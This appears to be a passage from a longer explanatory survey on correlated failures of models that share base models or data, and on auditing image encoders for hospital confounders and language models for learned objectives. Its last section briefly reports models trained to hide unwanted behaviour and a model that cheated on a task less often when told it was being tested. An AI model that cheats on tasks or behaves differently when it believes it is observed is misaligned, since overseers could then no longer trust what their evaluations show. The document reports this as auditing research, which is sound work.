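Researchers call the reliance of many decision-makers on the same algorithm, or on similar ones, algorithmic monoculture. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, devised a measure of the harm it could do. They were thinking of job applicants whom every employer's screening program rejects. For *k* systems with failure rates *f*₁ to *f*ₖ, the measure is

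*H* = (share of people whom all *k* systems fail) / (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ)

The denominator is the share expected if the failures were independent. A value of 1 means joint failures are as common as expected, and a higher value means the systems tend to fail the same people.

If five X-ray programs each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all five fail together in 0.1⁵ of cases, or once in 100,000. If a flaw in their shared encoder makes all five fail in 2% of cases, joint failure is at least 2,000 times as common. The table assumes that the programs' remaining failures are independent and that each program still fails 10% of the time overall.

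| | Independent failures | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of each program | 10% | 10% |
| Patients whom no program fails | 59% | 64% |
| Patients whom all five fail | 0.001% | 2% |
| *H* | 1 | 2,000 |

With the shared flaw, errors affect fewer patients, but each affected patient gets more of them on average. A supplier that tests only its own program can't detect this, because the program's failure rate is 10% whether or not the flaw is shared.

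The highest possible value of *H* depends on the number of systems and their accuracy. Five systems that each fail 10% of the time can't all fail at once more than 10% of the time, so *H* cannot exceed 10,000. The limit for two such systems is 10. Values of *H* are therefore comparable only between groups of similar size and accuracy.

A high *H* also doesn't prove that a shared component is responsible, because some cases are hard for every program. Suppose each program fails on 1% of the easy half of the X-rays and 19% of the hard half, so its overall failure rate is still 10%. Even if the programs share no components and fail independently within each half, all five fail together about twelve times as often as the simple calculation predicts. If 2% of the X-rays were too blurred for any program to read, *H* would be 2,000 even without a shared flaw.

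Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much this matters. They reanalysed the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, using a standard model from educational testing:

*P*(correct) = Φ(*aθ* + *d*)

Here *θ* is the language model's ability, *d* is higher for easier questions, *a* is how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Allowing for difficulty removed most of the apparent excess agreement between the models and turned some of it slightly negative.

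But this correction can hide a real monoculture. Jo and colleagues had to estimate the difficulty of each question from the models' own mistakes, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. They found almost no excess agreement when they analysed only OpenAI's models, but it appeared as they added other companies' models. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain any pattern of joint failure. A better test is to compare systems that share a base model with systems that do not, using the same cases.

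### Experiments with shared models

*Picking on the Same Person* first tested shared training data. Using 1,000 German credit contracts, Bommasani and colleagues trained one program to predict whether a loan was good and another to predict whether it was large. The two programs failed the same people more often when trained on the same contracts than on different ones, although their error rates were nearly identical. In census data, the effect was clear for individuals but almost absent for racial groups, so a check that compares only group averages could miss it.

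The results for shared base models were mixed. In one experiment, Bommasani and colleagues built separate classifiers to recognise earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They built them from CLIP, either with a frozen encoder or with full fine-tuning, and also trained networks of the same design from scratch. They expected the frozen encoder to give the highest *H* and training from scratch the lowest. The frozen encoder gave a higher *H* than full fine-tuning, but training from scratch gave the highest. They conjecture that networks trained only on the celebrity photographs all learned the quirks of that collection, while CLIP's broader training protected against this.

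The language experiment adapted RoBERTa to four tasks, such as classifying film reviews and news articles. As before, freezing the model led to the most homogeneous failures. Full fine-tuning led to about as much homogeneity as a method that changes only 0.08% of the weights, so the proportion of shared weights doesn't predict how homogeneous the failures are. The four datasets had no people in common, so the experiment could test only whether the classifiers failed the same gender, not whether they failed the same individuals. It also didn't compare these classifiers with models trained from scratch.

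*Different Models, Shared Failures* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of the five X-ray suppliers, because its programs all do the same job on the same patients. They outline a structure in a medical image, such as a polyp or a brain tumour. For each of 11 frozen encoders, the researchers trained four last layers that differed only in their random starting point. They scored each outline by its overlap with an expert's, then calculated the correlation between each pair of programs' scores across cases. Across five tasks, the average correlation was 0.87 to 0.96 for pairs with the same encoder or two closely related ones, and 0.23 to 0.68 for other pairs.

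Difficulty doesn't explain the gap, which grew on every task when Choi and colleagues estimated how hard each case was from the scores of other encoders and removed its influence. But high correlations are to be expected between programs with the same encoder, because they also had the same training images. Real suppliers would have different ones. The figures for different encoders from the same family may be a better guide to how much a common origin matters. In a larger set of 17 encoders, those from the same family correlated at 0.40 to 0.75, compared with 0.19 to 0.65 for those from different families.

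Full fine-tuning narrowed the gap on the tasks where it was tested, but this was not always an improvement. Programs with different encoders sometimes became more alike in their failures, plausibly because they were all learning from the same images.

Choi and colleagues also calculated how many independent programs a group is worth. If *M* programs have an average failure correlation of *ρ*, the effective number is

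*M* / (1 + (*M* − 1)*ρ*)

so four programs with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.6. Groups of four programs with four different encoders were worth between 1.56 and 2.92 on average, counting roughly the worst third of outlines as failures. A hospital that buys from suppliers with different base models therefore gets some protection, but less than the number of suppliers suggests.

### Whether different data break the link

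The main objection to the idea that models built on the same base will fail together is that firms fine-tune them on different data. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) partly supports this objection. Models fine-tuned from the same base on different datasets still had correlated errors, but the correlation was weaker when the datasets were less alike, such as one for sorting news and one for detecting emotions.

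Fine-tuning a shared model on different data may not remove a shared fault, because a cue that is absent from the fine-tuning examples can keep its weight. For example, five suppliers fine-tune the X-ray program that began with a weight of 2 on letters, each using a different set of X-rays without letters. Their programs end with weights on the lung reading between 2.5 and 3.5. The healthy patient with a lung reading of −0.5 and letters on the X-ray then scores between +0.25 and +0.75, so all five programs report disease. A supplier whose X-rays had letters on healthy and ill patients alike could avoid the fault.

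Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyse the problem for shared training data in general. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has an unusual but harmless feature. A training set of 1,000 patients then has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including nobody with the feature. If five programs all learn from one such set, there is a 37% chance that none of them has any evidence about these patients, and retraining on the same set can't supply it. If each program learns from its own independent set, the chance that all five lack this evidence is only 0.7%.

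Pretraining data resemble the single shared set because every product depends on them. Cohen and colleagues add that redoing the fine-tuning alone cannot, in general, repair a blind spot in a shared base model. This is a worst-case result, so a supplier whose own images include the neglected patients may still be able to correct it, particularly by fine-tuning the whole encoder.

### Failures in the same direction

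When a question has only two possible answers, two systems that both get it wrong must give the same answer, so any of the five X-ray programs that failed on the same case also failed in the same direction. Questions with more than two options can show whether systems that fail together also choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two language models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they chose at random among three wrong answers. Errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same company or with the same base architecture. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so part of the agreement would probably occur between unrelated models too.

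Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found that models from three companies tend to err in the same direction. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the model's probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula for groups, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

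That correlation overstates how much bias the models share, because unpredictable outcomes push all forecasters' errors up and down together. If one forecaster always says 40% and another always says 60%, their errors differ by the same amount on every question and so correlate perfectly, even though the second leans more toward yes. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence that they are biased in the same direction.

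Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. The study compared forecasts that users of a prediction website made on 179 questions before and after ChatGPT's launch, and found that they had moved slightly towards the models' answers. After Spiro accounted for forecasts moving towards the true outcome, the remaining shift was too small to distinguish from zero. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and these users were more accurate than any of the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models. Before ChatGPT, the users' errors already varied across topics in a similar way to the models' errors (a correlation of 0.87, though over only five topics). Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. If so, systems can share biases because they learned from similar text, even without a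 shared base model.

Another link is distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, its teacher. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured how many different hostile inputs it took to make the models in a group misbehave. It took fewer after the models had trained on the same teacher's outputs. The group's resistance fell faster than that of individual models, so testing each model separately would understate the change. Ritch's comparison of weights can't detect such a link on its own. A small Llama model that Meta had cut down from a larger one and then trained at length by distillation was at a distance of 1.565 from its parent, almost as far as an unrelated model.

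None of these studies shows several agents inheriting the same wrong goal from one base model. The reward model results come closest, since models built on Llama leaned towards agency and those built on Gemma towards communion, regardless of who trained them. The robot experiments are evidence against such inheritance, because the policies learned their shortcuts from the demonstrations, which would differ from firm to firm. To show that agents inherit a wrong goal, researchers would have to fine-tune many agents from one base model on different data and find that they pursue the same unintended outcome more often than agents built on other base models do.

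### One repair for many systems

A shared base model also lets developers correct a known flaw in one place. In the example of the five X-ray programs, suppose a repair removes the shared flaw and leaves only the independent failures. Each program's failure rate falls from 10% to about 8%, but the rate at which all five fail together falls from 2% to about 0.0004%. Most of the benefit goes to patients who seek a second opinion, so a single supplier may have little reason to pay for the repair. The base model's developer is better placed to make it for everyone.

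A repair to the base model doesn't reach existing products automatically. A supplier with a frozen encoder has to install the new version and probably retrain its last layer, because the representation has changed. A supplier that fine-tuned the whole encoder has its own altered copy and may have to repeat the fine-tuning. Adapters are in principle easier to move to a corrected base model, but they were trained to work with the old weights and need testing with the new ones. If the records of which base model a product came from are wrong, the supplier may not know that the repair applies to its product.

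Correcting a shared encoder can also spread a new fault as widely as the old one, because some products need the printed text that an X-ray program should ignore. The developer can avoid this by offering both the original and the corrected encoder, but each firm then has to know which one its task requires.

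## Auditing image encoders before a task is chosen

A base model's developer can repair a shared flaw for every customer, but only if someone finds it first. An audit of the encoder itself has to find the misleading feature among everything the encoder represents. It also has to show that the feature is dominant, because a good general encoder represents many harmless features. Finally, it has to predict harm in systems nobody has built yet, or the developer will have little reason to act.

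Pathology is the best available test of whether auditors can assess an image encoder before its task is chosen. Companies and universities have released many encoders for microscope images of tissue, and researchers have compared about 20 of them on the same confounder, the hospital that prepared the slide. The hospital is irrelevant to the diagnosis but can correlate with it, and auditors can treat it as spurious without knowing exactly what a customer will build.

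### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

To look for cancer, a laboratory cuts a thin slice of tissue, stains it and scans it. Software divides the scan into small square tiles, and the encoder turns each tile into a representation. Laboratories cut, stain and scan differently, so each leaves its own signature in its images. If one hospital contributes mostly malignant slides and another mostly healthy ones, a classifier can learn to recognize the signatures instead of the disease.

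de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced a measure of this danger called the Robustness Index. They took 2,000 tiles covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each tile, they found the 50 tiles with the most similar representations and counted how many had the same cancer type and how many came from the same centre. The index was the first total divided by the second. If a typical tile has 30 neighbours with its cancer type and 40 from its own centre, the index is 0.75.

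Of the ten encoders de Jong and colleagues tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. To see whether this affected diagnosis, they classified each tile by a vote among its nearest neighbours and examined the neighbours responsible for the errors. For the two cancer types with tiles from all five centres, a fifth of these neighbours would have come from the tile's own centre by chance. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did, so the errors followed the hospital signature.

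In this first version of the index, a neighbour that shares both the cancer type and the centre counts on both sides of the ratio, although it reveals nothing about which of the two made the tiles similar. Jonah Kömen and colleagues changed the formula for PathoROB, a public benchmark that they published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. Their version uses only neighbours that match the tile in one respect:

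RI = Σ *T* / Σ (*T* + *H*)

For each tile, *T* is the number of neighbours with the same tissue type from another hospital, and *H* is the number with a different tissue type from the same hospital. The index is the sum of *T* over all tiles divided by the sum of *T* + *H*. It ranges from 0, when all the counted neighbours share the tile's hospital, to 1, when they all share its tissue type. Suppose a tumour tile from hospital A has eleven neighbours: eight tumour tiles from A, two healthy tiles from A and one tumour tile from hospital B. The eight don't count because they match the tile on both tissue and hospital, so this tile alone would give an index of 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33.

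PathoROB covers 28 tissue classes and 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of its creators work, all 20 encoders tested had robustness deficits, and a simple classifier could identify the hospital from the representation with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier built on such an encoder confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because the tile came from a hospital it associated with healthy tissue. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarises an earlier version of the study, reports robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877. Encoders with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69).

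### From counting neighbours to measuring distances

*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, July 2026), from Radboud University Medical Center, identifies three faults in the index. First, it ignores distance, so a neighbour that barely makes the list counts as much as a near-duplicate. Second, it gives only one score for the whole collection, so it can't show which tiles are vulnerable. Third, it leaves out any tile whose neighbours each match it in both respects or in neither. The group demonstrated the third fault on Camelyon, a set of 20,400 lymph-node tiles from two Dutch hospitals, with equal numbers of tumour and normal tiles from each. Only 10% to 46% of the tiles contributed to the index, depending on the encoder, so different encoders were scored on different tiles. The index used the 11 nearest neighbours, but the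 first informative neighbour was typically about the 149th nearest.

Their replacement, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin or CRoMa, searches outward from each tile until it has found five informative neighbours of each kind. It then compares their average distances:

CRoMa = (*d*_hospital − *d*_tissue) / (*d*_hospital + *d*_tissue)

Here *d*_tissue is the average distance to the five nearest tiles with the same tissue type from another hospital, and *d*_hospital is the average distance to the five nearest tiles with a different tissue type from the same hospital. Suppose a tumour tile from hospital A is on average 0.2 away from the nearest tumour tiles from hospital B and 0.3 away from the nearest healthy tiles from A. Its margin is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.2, so tissue matters more than the hospital. If the two distances are swapped, the margin is −0.2 and the hospital matters more.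 The action margin for robot policies has a similar form, but Gerigk and colleagues could calculate it only after robot training. CRoMa needs only the frozen encoder and a set of labelled tiles.

The table shows the Camelyon results for seven of the 20 pathology encoders and for DINOv2-B, an encoder trained on ordinary photographs. The accuracy figures come from votes among nearest neighbours.

| Encoder | Tissue accuracy (%) | Hospital accuracy (%) | Robustness Index | Median CRoMa | Tiles with CRoMa of 0 or less (%) |
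|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8 | 95.7 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 12.9 |
| CONCH | 97.1 | 95.4 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 22.5 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3 | 92.7 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 9.2 |
| Midnight-12k | 97.6 | 97.7 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 35.4 |
| UNI | 98.2 | 99.9 | 0.11 | −0.03 | 65.1 |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4 | 99.9 | 0.02 | −0.21 | 93.2 |
| Hibou-L | 97.1 | 100.0 | 0.01 | −0.44 | 99.3 |
| DINOv2-B | 91.9 | 91.2 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 34.5 |

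Across all 20 pathology encoders, the vote identified the hospital with 91% to 100% accuracy and the tissue with 93% to 99%. Every encoder therefore encoded both, but they differed in which one dominated and by how much. CONCH and Hibou-L recognised tissue equally well, yet their median margins were 0.20 and −0.44. In CONCH, a typical tile was 1.5 times as far from the other tissue type at its own hospital as from the same tissue type at the other hospital. In Hibou-L, a typical tile was about 2.6 times as far from the same tissue type at the other hospital as from the other tissue type at its own hospital.

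Thirteen encoders had a positive median margin, but an encoder with a positive median can still have many vulnerable tiles. Virchow2 and CONCH had the same median, although the hospital mattered at least as much as the tissue for 12.9% of tiles in one and 22.5% in the other. In every encoder, the worst tenth of tiles had a negative average margin, from −0.07 in GenBio-PathFM to −0.66 in Hibou-L. The worst tenth also had a negative average in every encoder on two other collections, one of oesophageal tissue and one of four cancer types.

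DINOv2-B had a higher median than 11 of the 20 specialised encoders, although it was less accurate on tissue. Training on pathology images can apparently strengthen an encoder's representation of the hospital signature as well as of the biology. Stains recur, so they help an encoder match images, as the anglers did in the fish photographs.

A simpler measurement, the accuracy with which a vote among neighbouring tiles identified the hospital, would have ranked the encoders almost identically. Its rank correlation with the median margin was −0.94. The vote succeeds only if nearby tiles come from the same hospital, so it already reflects how strongly the hospital shapes the distances. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a cue dominates whenever it is encoded. The vote may be enough for choosing between encoders, but CRoMa also gives every tile a score. This could help a developer find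 the kinds of tissue where the hospital dominates, though Grisi and colleagues have not yet demonstrated that use.

### Whether the margin predicts harm

An audit of a base model is useful only if its scores correlate with losses of accuracy in products later built on the model. To test this, Grisi and colleagues trained final layers on the frozen encoders and varied how strongly tissue type was associated with hospital in the training data. They measured the association with Cramér's *V*, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each hospital supplies only one tissue type. With two equally common tissue types and two equally large hospitals, *V* is 0.5 if hospital A supplies 75% of the tumour tiles and 25% of the healthy ones. They kept the number of training tiles and the overall share of each tissue type and hospital constant. The test tiles were balanced, so a classifier that relied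 on the hospital would lose accuracy.

They expressed each loss as a share of the classifier's above-chance accuracy at *V* = 0, then averaged these shares over the whole range of *V*. For example, a two-way classifier that falls from 90% to 70% has lost half of its 40 points above chance.

Encoders with higher margins lost less accuracy. On tiles from the hospitals used in training, the rank correlation between median margin and preserved accuracy was 0.88 to 0.93 in the three collections. On tiles from other hospitals it was 0.64 to 0.85, probably because this test also measures how well a classifier performs on unfamiliar slides in general. The older Robustness Index predicted losses on tiles from the training hospitals about equally well, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.92.

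This is the strongest evidence so far that an inspector can predict harm from the representation alone, but it covers only part of what an audit is meant to do. On both Camelyon and the four-cancer collection, the researchers calculated the margins and tested the classifiers on the same tiles, with the same tissue labels. They therefore showed only that the margin predicts a classifier's vulnerability on a known task, with a known confounder and a frozen encoder. A rank correlation shows which encoder is likely to lose more, but not whether the loss would be acceptable in a clinic.

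The margin needs tissue labels as well as hospital labels, so an auditor has to choose at least a sample task. An encoder that scores well for detecting cancer may still score poorly for grading it. Grisi and colleagues tested four encoders that represent a whole slide at once. When the task was to separate cancerous from benign prostate biopsies, PRISM had a clearly positive median margin of 0.26. When the task was to assign biopsies to six grades, all four medians were negative. The two sets of biopsies also differed in other ways, so the finer labels may not fully explain the drop.

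Rankings were more stable than scores. The rankings from the three tile collections correlated at 0.88 to 0.92, although Midnight-12k rose from seventh on Camelyon to first on the other two. It was trained only on the public archive that supplied one of those collections, so part of its rise may come from familiarity with the test material. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*, a separate comparison of ten encoders, supports the top and bottom of the rankings. When classifiers sorted tiles from new hospitals and scanners into several tissue classes, Hibou-L and Phikon-v2 lost the most accuracy and Virchow2 was among the most robust. Performance stayed high on the simpler task of deciding whether a whole slide contained a tumour, so the same weakness did much less damage there.

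An encoder near the top of the ranking can still fail badly if the cue and the disease are inseparable in the training data. In *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) took all their normal training tiles from one Camelyon hospital and all their tumour tiles from the other, then reversed the pairing in the test, so that the hospital cue indicated the wrong label for every tile. The existing pathology encoders, including Virchow2 and CONCH, fell to an AUC near zero, meaning the classifiers ranked almost every pair of tumour and normal tiles the wrong way round. The same encoders did well with balanced training data. A high margin can thus reduce the harm from a partial correlation, but if two features are perfectly correlated in the training data, it can't ensure that the last layer uses the one the developer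 meant.

### Corrections and their side effects

Pathologists usually label whole slides rather than individual tiles, so a practical classifier has to combine the representations of thousands of tiles into one diagnosis. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hospital signature survives this step. They used six frozen encoders, two methods of combining tiles and four datasets of skin, breast and lung cancer, each with slides from two hospitals. They trained classifiers at five levels of *V*, from 0 to 1, and tested them on slides in which hospital and diagnosis were unrelated.

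Accuracy generally fell as the correlation rose, so the signature affected the final diagnosis. The area under the curve of accuracy against *V* combines accuracy and robustness in one score. A classifier that stayed at 90% throughout would score 90, and one that fell steadily from 90% to 50% would score 70.

Two encoders that had learned from images paired with text, CONCH and KEEP, had the least hospital-dominated representations, possibly because captions usually describe the tissue and not the scanner. But training with text does not guarantee robustness, since MUSK, another encoder trained this way, had a median CRoMa of only 0.04. Robust representations also did not always lead to good classifiers. With the simpler method of combining tiles, KEEP scored 85.7 on one breast-cancer dataset but 54.8 on the lymph-node slides of CAMELYON16, the lowest of the six encoders on those slides.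 Because the score mixes accuracy with robustness, KEEP may simply have been poor at recognising those tumours.

Carretero and colleagues then tried ComBat, a standard correction from genetics that shifts and rescales each hospital's representations to remove differences between hospitals. The robustness score fell in 34 of 48 configurations and rose in 14, with an average change of −0.63 points. Nine of the 14 improvements were on CAMELYON16. On the breast-cancer dataset where KEEP had done well, the correction lowered 11 of 12 scores, including KEEP's, which fell by as much as 8.5 points.

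One possible reason is that a hospital's average partly reflects how common the disease is among its slides. Suppose a number in the representation is 1 for every tumour slide and 0 for every healthy slide, with no hospital effect. If 90% of hospital A's slides and 10% of hospital B's show tumours, the averages are 0.9 and 0.1. Subtracting each hospital's average from its own slides turns a tumour slide from A into 0.1 and a healthy slide from B into −0.1, which shrinks the gap between them from 1 to 0.2. A correction that takes the diagnosis into account can reduce this damage, but a base model's developer doesn't know every diagnosis that customers will want.

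Zhang and colleagues also tried adjusting the stain colours before encoding, which improved the results of their reversed test but did not solve the problem. Their own method works because they could say in a prompt what to ignore. They prompt a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to describe the biology of groups of tiles in words and to leave out colour and brightness. A second model then turns the descriptions into numbers. On the lymph-node slides, classifiers built on these numbers stayed almost perfect even in the reversed test. On lung-cancer slides, they lost accuracy as the correlation grew, as the other methods did, but they were the only ones that stayed above chance at the highest level of correlation.

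Retraining the encoder looks more promising than adjusting its output. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that further training raised the average PathoROB index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87 and improved their performance on later tasks. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), every encoder's index rose by 0.048 to 0.366, while how well nearby tiles separated the tissue classes changed only slightly. These results support repairing the base model once for all its users.

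The PathoROB index is now a less independent measure. Developers advertise their scores on it, including Aignostics, which helped create the benchmark. Training against differences in stain and scanner can raise the score without addressing a confounder that the benchmark leaves out, such as patient age. Grisi and colleagues acknowledge that CRoMa can't identify a confounder that nobody has specified. In pathology, auditors already knew to test for the hospital, because researchers had suspected it for years and archives record it for each slide.

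### Cues that nobody has named

Maps that show which parts of a picture influenced a model seem able to reveal unsuspected cues, since one exposed the source tag on the horse photographs. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using classifiers into which they had planted faults. One classifier estimated bone age from hand X-rays, and every training image of a child before puberty carried a hospital tag. Other classifiers learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers counted a model as faulty if adding the cue changed its answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if no cue did so more than 10% of the time.

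When the tag was in the picture, the maps highlighted it for models that relied on it, but often also for models that ignored it. The researchers scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. In a task on dog breeds, four mapping methods scored 0.71 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for models that ignored it, so an inspector could hardly have told the two kinds of model apart. The difference was clearer on the hand X-rays, where the scores were 0.65 to 0.81 for models that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for those that ignored it. None of the methods dealt reliably with the blurred background, which has no distinct patch to highlight.

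An inspector who doesn't suspect the tag may also look only at pictures without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that faulty and sound models produced for such pictures. For the hand X-rays, three of the four methods produced maps with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by their rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. The difference is little help to the inspector, because a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture, and the inspector has no sound model to compare it with.

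A study with 200 participants gives more direct evidence. The participants saw a dog classifier's predictions, usually with one of three kinds of explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. Among those who hadn't been told about possible cues, the median rating for faulty models was 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 without any. The explanations made people warier but did not lead them to reject the model. Among participants who knew which cues to look for, only those given a method called TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much the output depends on a concept that the user supplies, so it can only test for cues the user already suspects.

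In response, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different way to score explanations and judged some of them more favourably. SpRAy, an automated search method from Lapuschkin and colleagues, groups the explanation maps of many pictures so that a person can inspect a few typical patterns instead of thousands of maps. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that SpRAy struggled with complex features and with datasets where few examples broke the correlation, which are the datasets where a model is most likely to learn a shortcut. Many repair methods need labels for the cue, so failing to find it can also prevent the repair.

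Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, had more success by adding a language model to the search. Their procedure starts from a fine-tuned classifier and sorts pictures into two groups by their representations. From the most typical pictures in each group, it picks the small patches that differ most from the other group. One model describes these patches in words and another summarises the descriptions. A person can then judge whether the summary names something irrelevant. Without a person, the procedure chooses the group that contains mostly one class and where the classifier confidently gets that class right and the other wrong.

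For example, a hospital tag appeared on the knee X-rays of half the healthy patients and 2.5% of the arthritic ones, and the summaries included the letters "L" and "R" and the number 14. The program then removed similar patches from each picture and retrained the last layer. Accuracy on arthritic knees with a tag rose from 37.3% to 81.7%. Accuracy on malignant skin lesions photographed with a coloured bandage, which the classifier associated with benign lesions, rose from 51.7% to 74.7%. The process took about two minutes on a laptop.

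Fifty participants who saw only the summaries picked out the shortcut 91.2% of the time, compared with 51.3% by chance. This doesn't contradict the earlier study, because these participants knew they were looking for a shortcut, while the participants who failed in that study had to suspect one on their own. Kuhn and colleagues also report that the procedure failed on photographs of celebrities, where the known shortcut was gender. It found the colour of clothes, jewellery and neckties, which are signs of gender, but removing the neckties would leave most of the shortcut in place.

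The procedure also needs a finished classifier and its class labels, so it doesn't audit the base model. BiLRP examines the encoder itself and requires neither a named cue nor a task. However, Kauffmann and colleagues did not measure how often other inspectors using it would find such cues or see faults that weren't there.

### The cost of false alarms

False alarms matter more for a base model than for a single product because a base model represents so many things. Suppose an inspector examines 1,000 features, of which 10 would mislead later products. A method that catches nine of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the 990 harmless ones will flag about 59 features, about 50 of them harmless. Removing all 59 could do more damage than leaving the nine misleading ones in place, since some customers may need the harmless features, as some need CLIP's ability to read.

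Few studies measure this error rate, and those that do count different things.

| Method | What it examines | Must someone name the cue? | Evidence on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRoMa (Grisi and colleagues) | Frozen encoder | Yes | None, since it scores a suspect that the user supplies |
| BiLRP (Kauffmann and colleagues) | Frozen encoder | No | Not measured |
| Influence maps (Adebayo and colleagues) | Finished classifier | No, but they worked poorly without a named cue | Often highlighted a tag that the model ignored |
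| Patch groups (Kuhn and colleagues) | Finished classifier | No | Removed patches from 0% to 8.5% of pictures without the shortcut |

The last figure is encouraging, but it measures errors on individual pictures in datasets that all contained a shortcut. In automatic mode, the procedure always selects one of the two groups, so it would flag one even in a classifier without a fault. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) includes tests on sound classifiers that had not learned a shortcut. The experimenters planted five misleading cues, and the classifiers learned to use four. The search described three of these clearly and the fourth only vaguely, as a continuous sound when it was wind. It raised no false alarms for the classifiers without a shortcut. Five planted cues are too few to estimate a reliable error rate, and this search also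 worked on finished classifiers.

Someone testing a finished product can check a suspected cue by adding it to ordinary pictures and seeing whether the answers change. An encoder alone produces no answers, so its auditor has to train classifiers on top of it. The experiments with rising *V* suggest doing this for several sample tasks, varying how closely the flagged feature tracks the label in the training data, and testing the classifiers on balanced data. If the encoder stays frozen, each trial requires training only a last layer. A feature that lowers accuracy across many trials is worth repairing in the base model, while one that does harm in a single task may be better left to the firm that has chosen that task. Full fine-tuning would need its own trials, because Salman and colleagues found that a model's sensitivity to a cue before fine-tuning poorly predicted its sensitivity afterwards.

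## Auditing language models for learned objectives

An auditor who suspects that an image encoder relies on a hospital tag can add the tag to a picture and see what changes. A language model's objective can't be located in part of an input like this, so the auditor has to infer it from a pattern of choices over many conversations. A single choice usually fits several objectives. If a model praises a user's research plan, the plan may deserve it, or the model may flatter everyone, or it may flatter only the employees of one company.

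Finding a concept inside a model is only weak evidence that the model has a matching goal, because a model has to represent many aims that it doesn't pursue. It needs the concept of blackmail to summarise a crime novel or to refuse a blackmailer's request. Base models are even harder to audit, because they can continue the words of almost any speaker, and the prompt determines whose aims shape the output. Fine-tuned models keep some of this ability. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained models to play an assistant that hides some unwanted behaviour. When an auditor made such a model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's, the message sometimes revealed the behaviour.

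Tests of behaviour can also mislead if a model acts differently when it is told about them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from one task, but they are a reason to examine a model's internals as well as its answers.

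### Splitting a representation into features

A common tool for examining internals is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), with which Wang and colleagues found the persona features in GPT-4o. At each word, a language model computes a representation **h**. The SAE is a separate network with a large dictionary of directions, **d**₁, **d**₂ and so on. It computes a strength *f*ᵢ for each direction, which is never negative, and rebuilds the representation as a weighted sum. Leaving out a constant, this is

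**ĥ** = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ

In the standard version, training adjusts the directions and the rule for computing the strengths to reduce

‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

The training loss of a sparse autoencoder has two terms. The first measures reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to zero. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues call the result a sparse, linear reconstruction (*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*).

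For example, suppose a representation has only two numbers and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), active on French texts; (0, 1), active on legal texts; and (0.6, 0.8), active on texts about French law. The SAE can rebuild the representation (3, 4) exactly by using the first direction with strength 3 and the second with strength 4, or by using the third alone with strength 5. The total strength is 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training favours using the third direction alone.

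But the "law" direction in this example now has a strength of zero on a text plainly about law, so an inspector who relies on it would miss that text.

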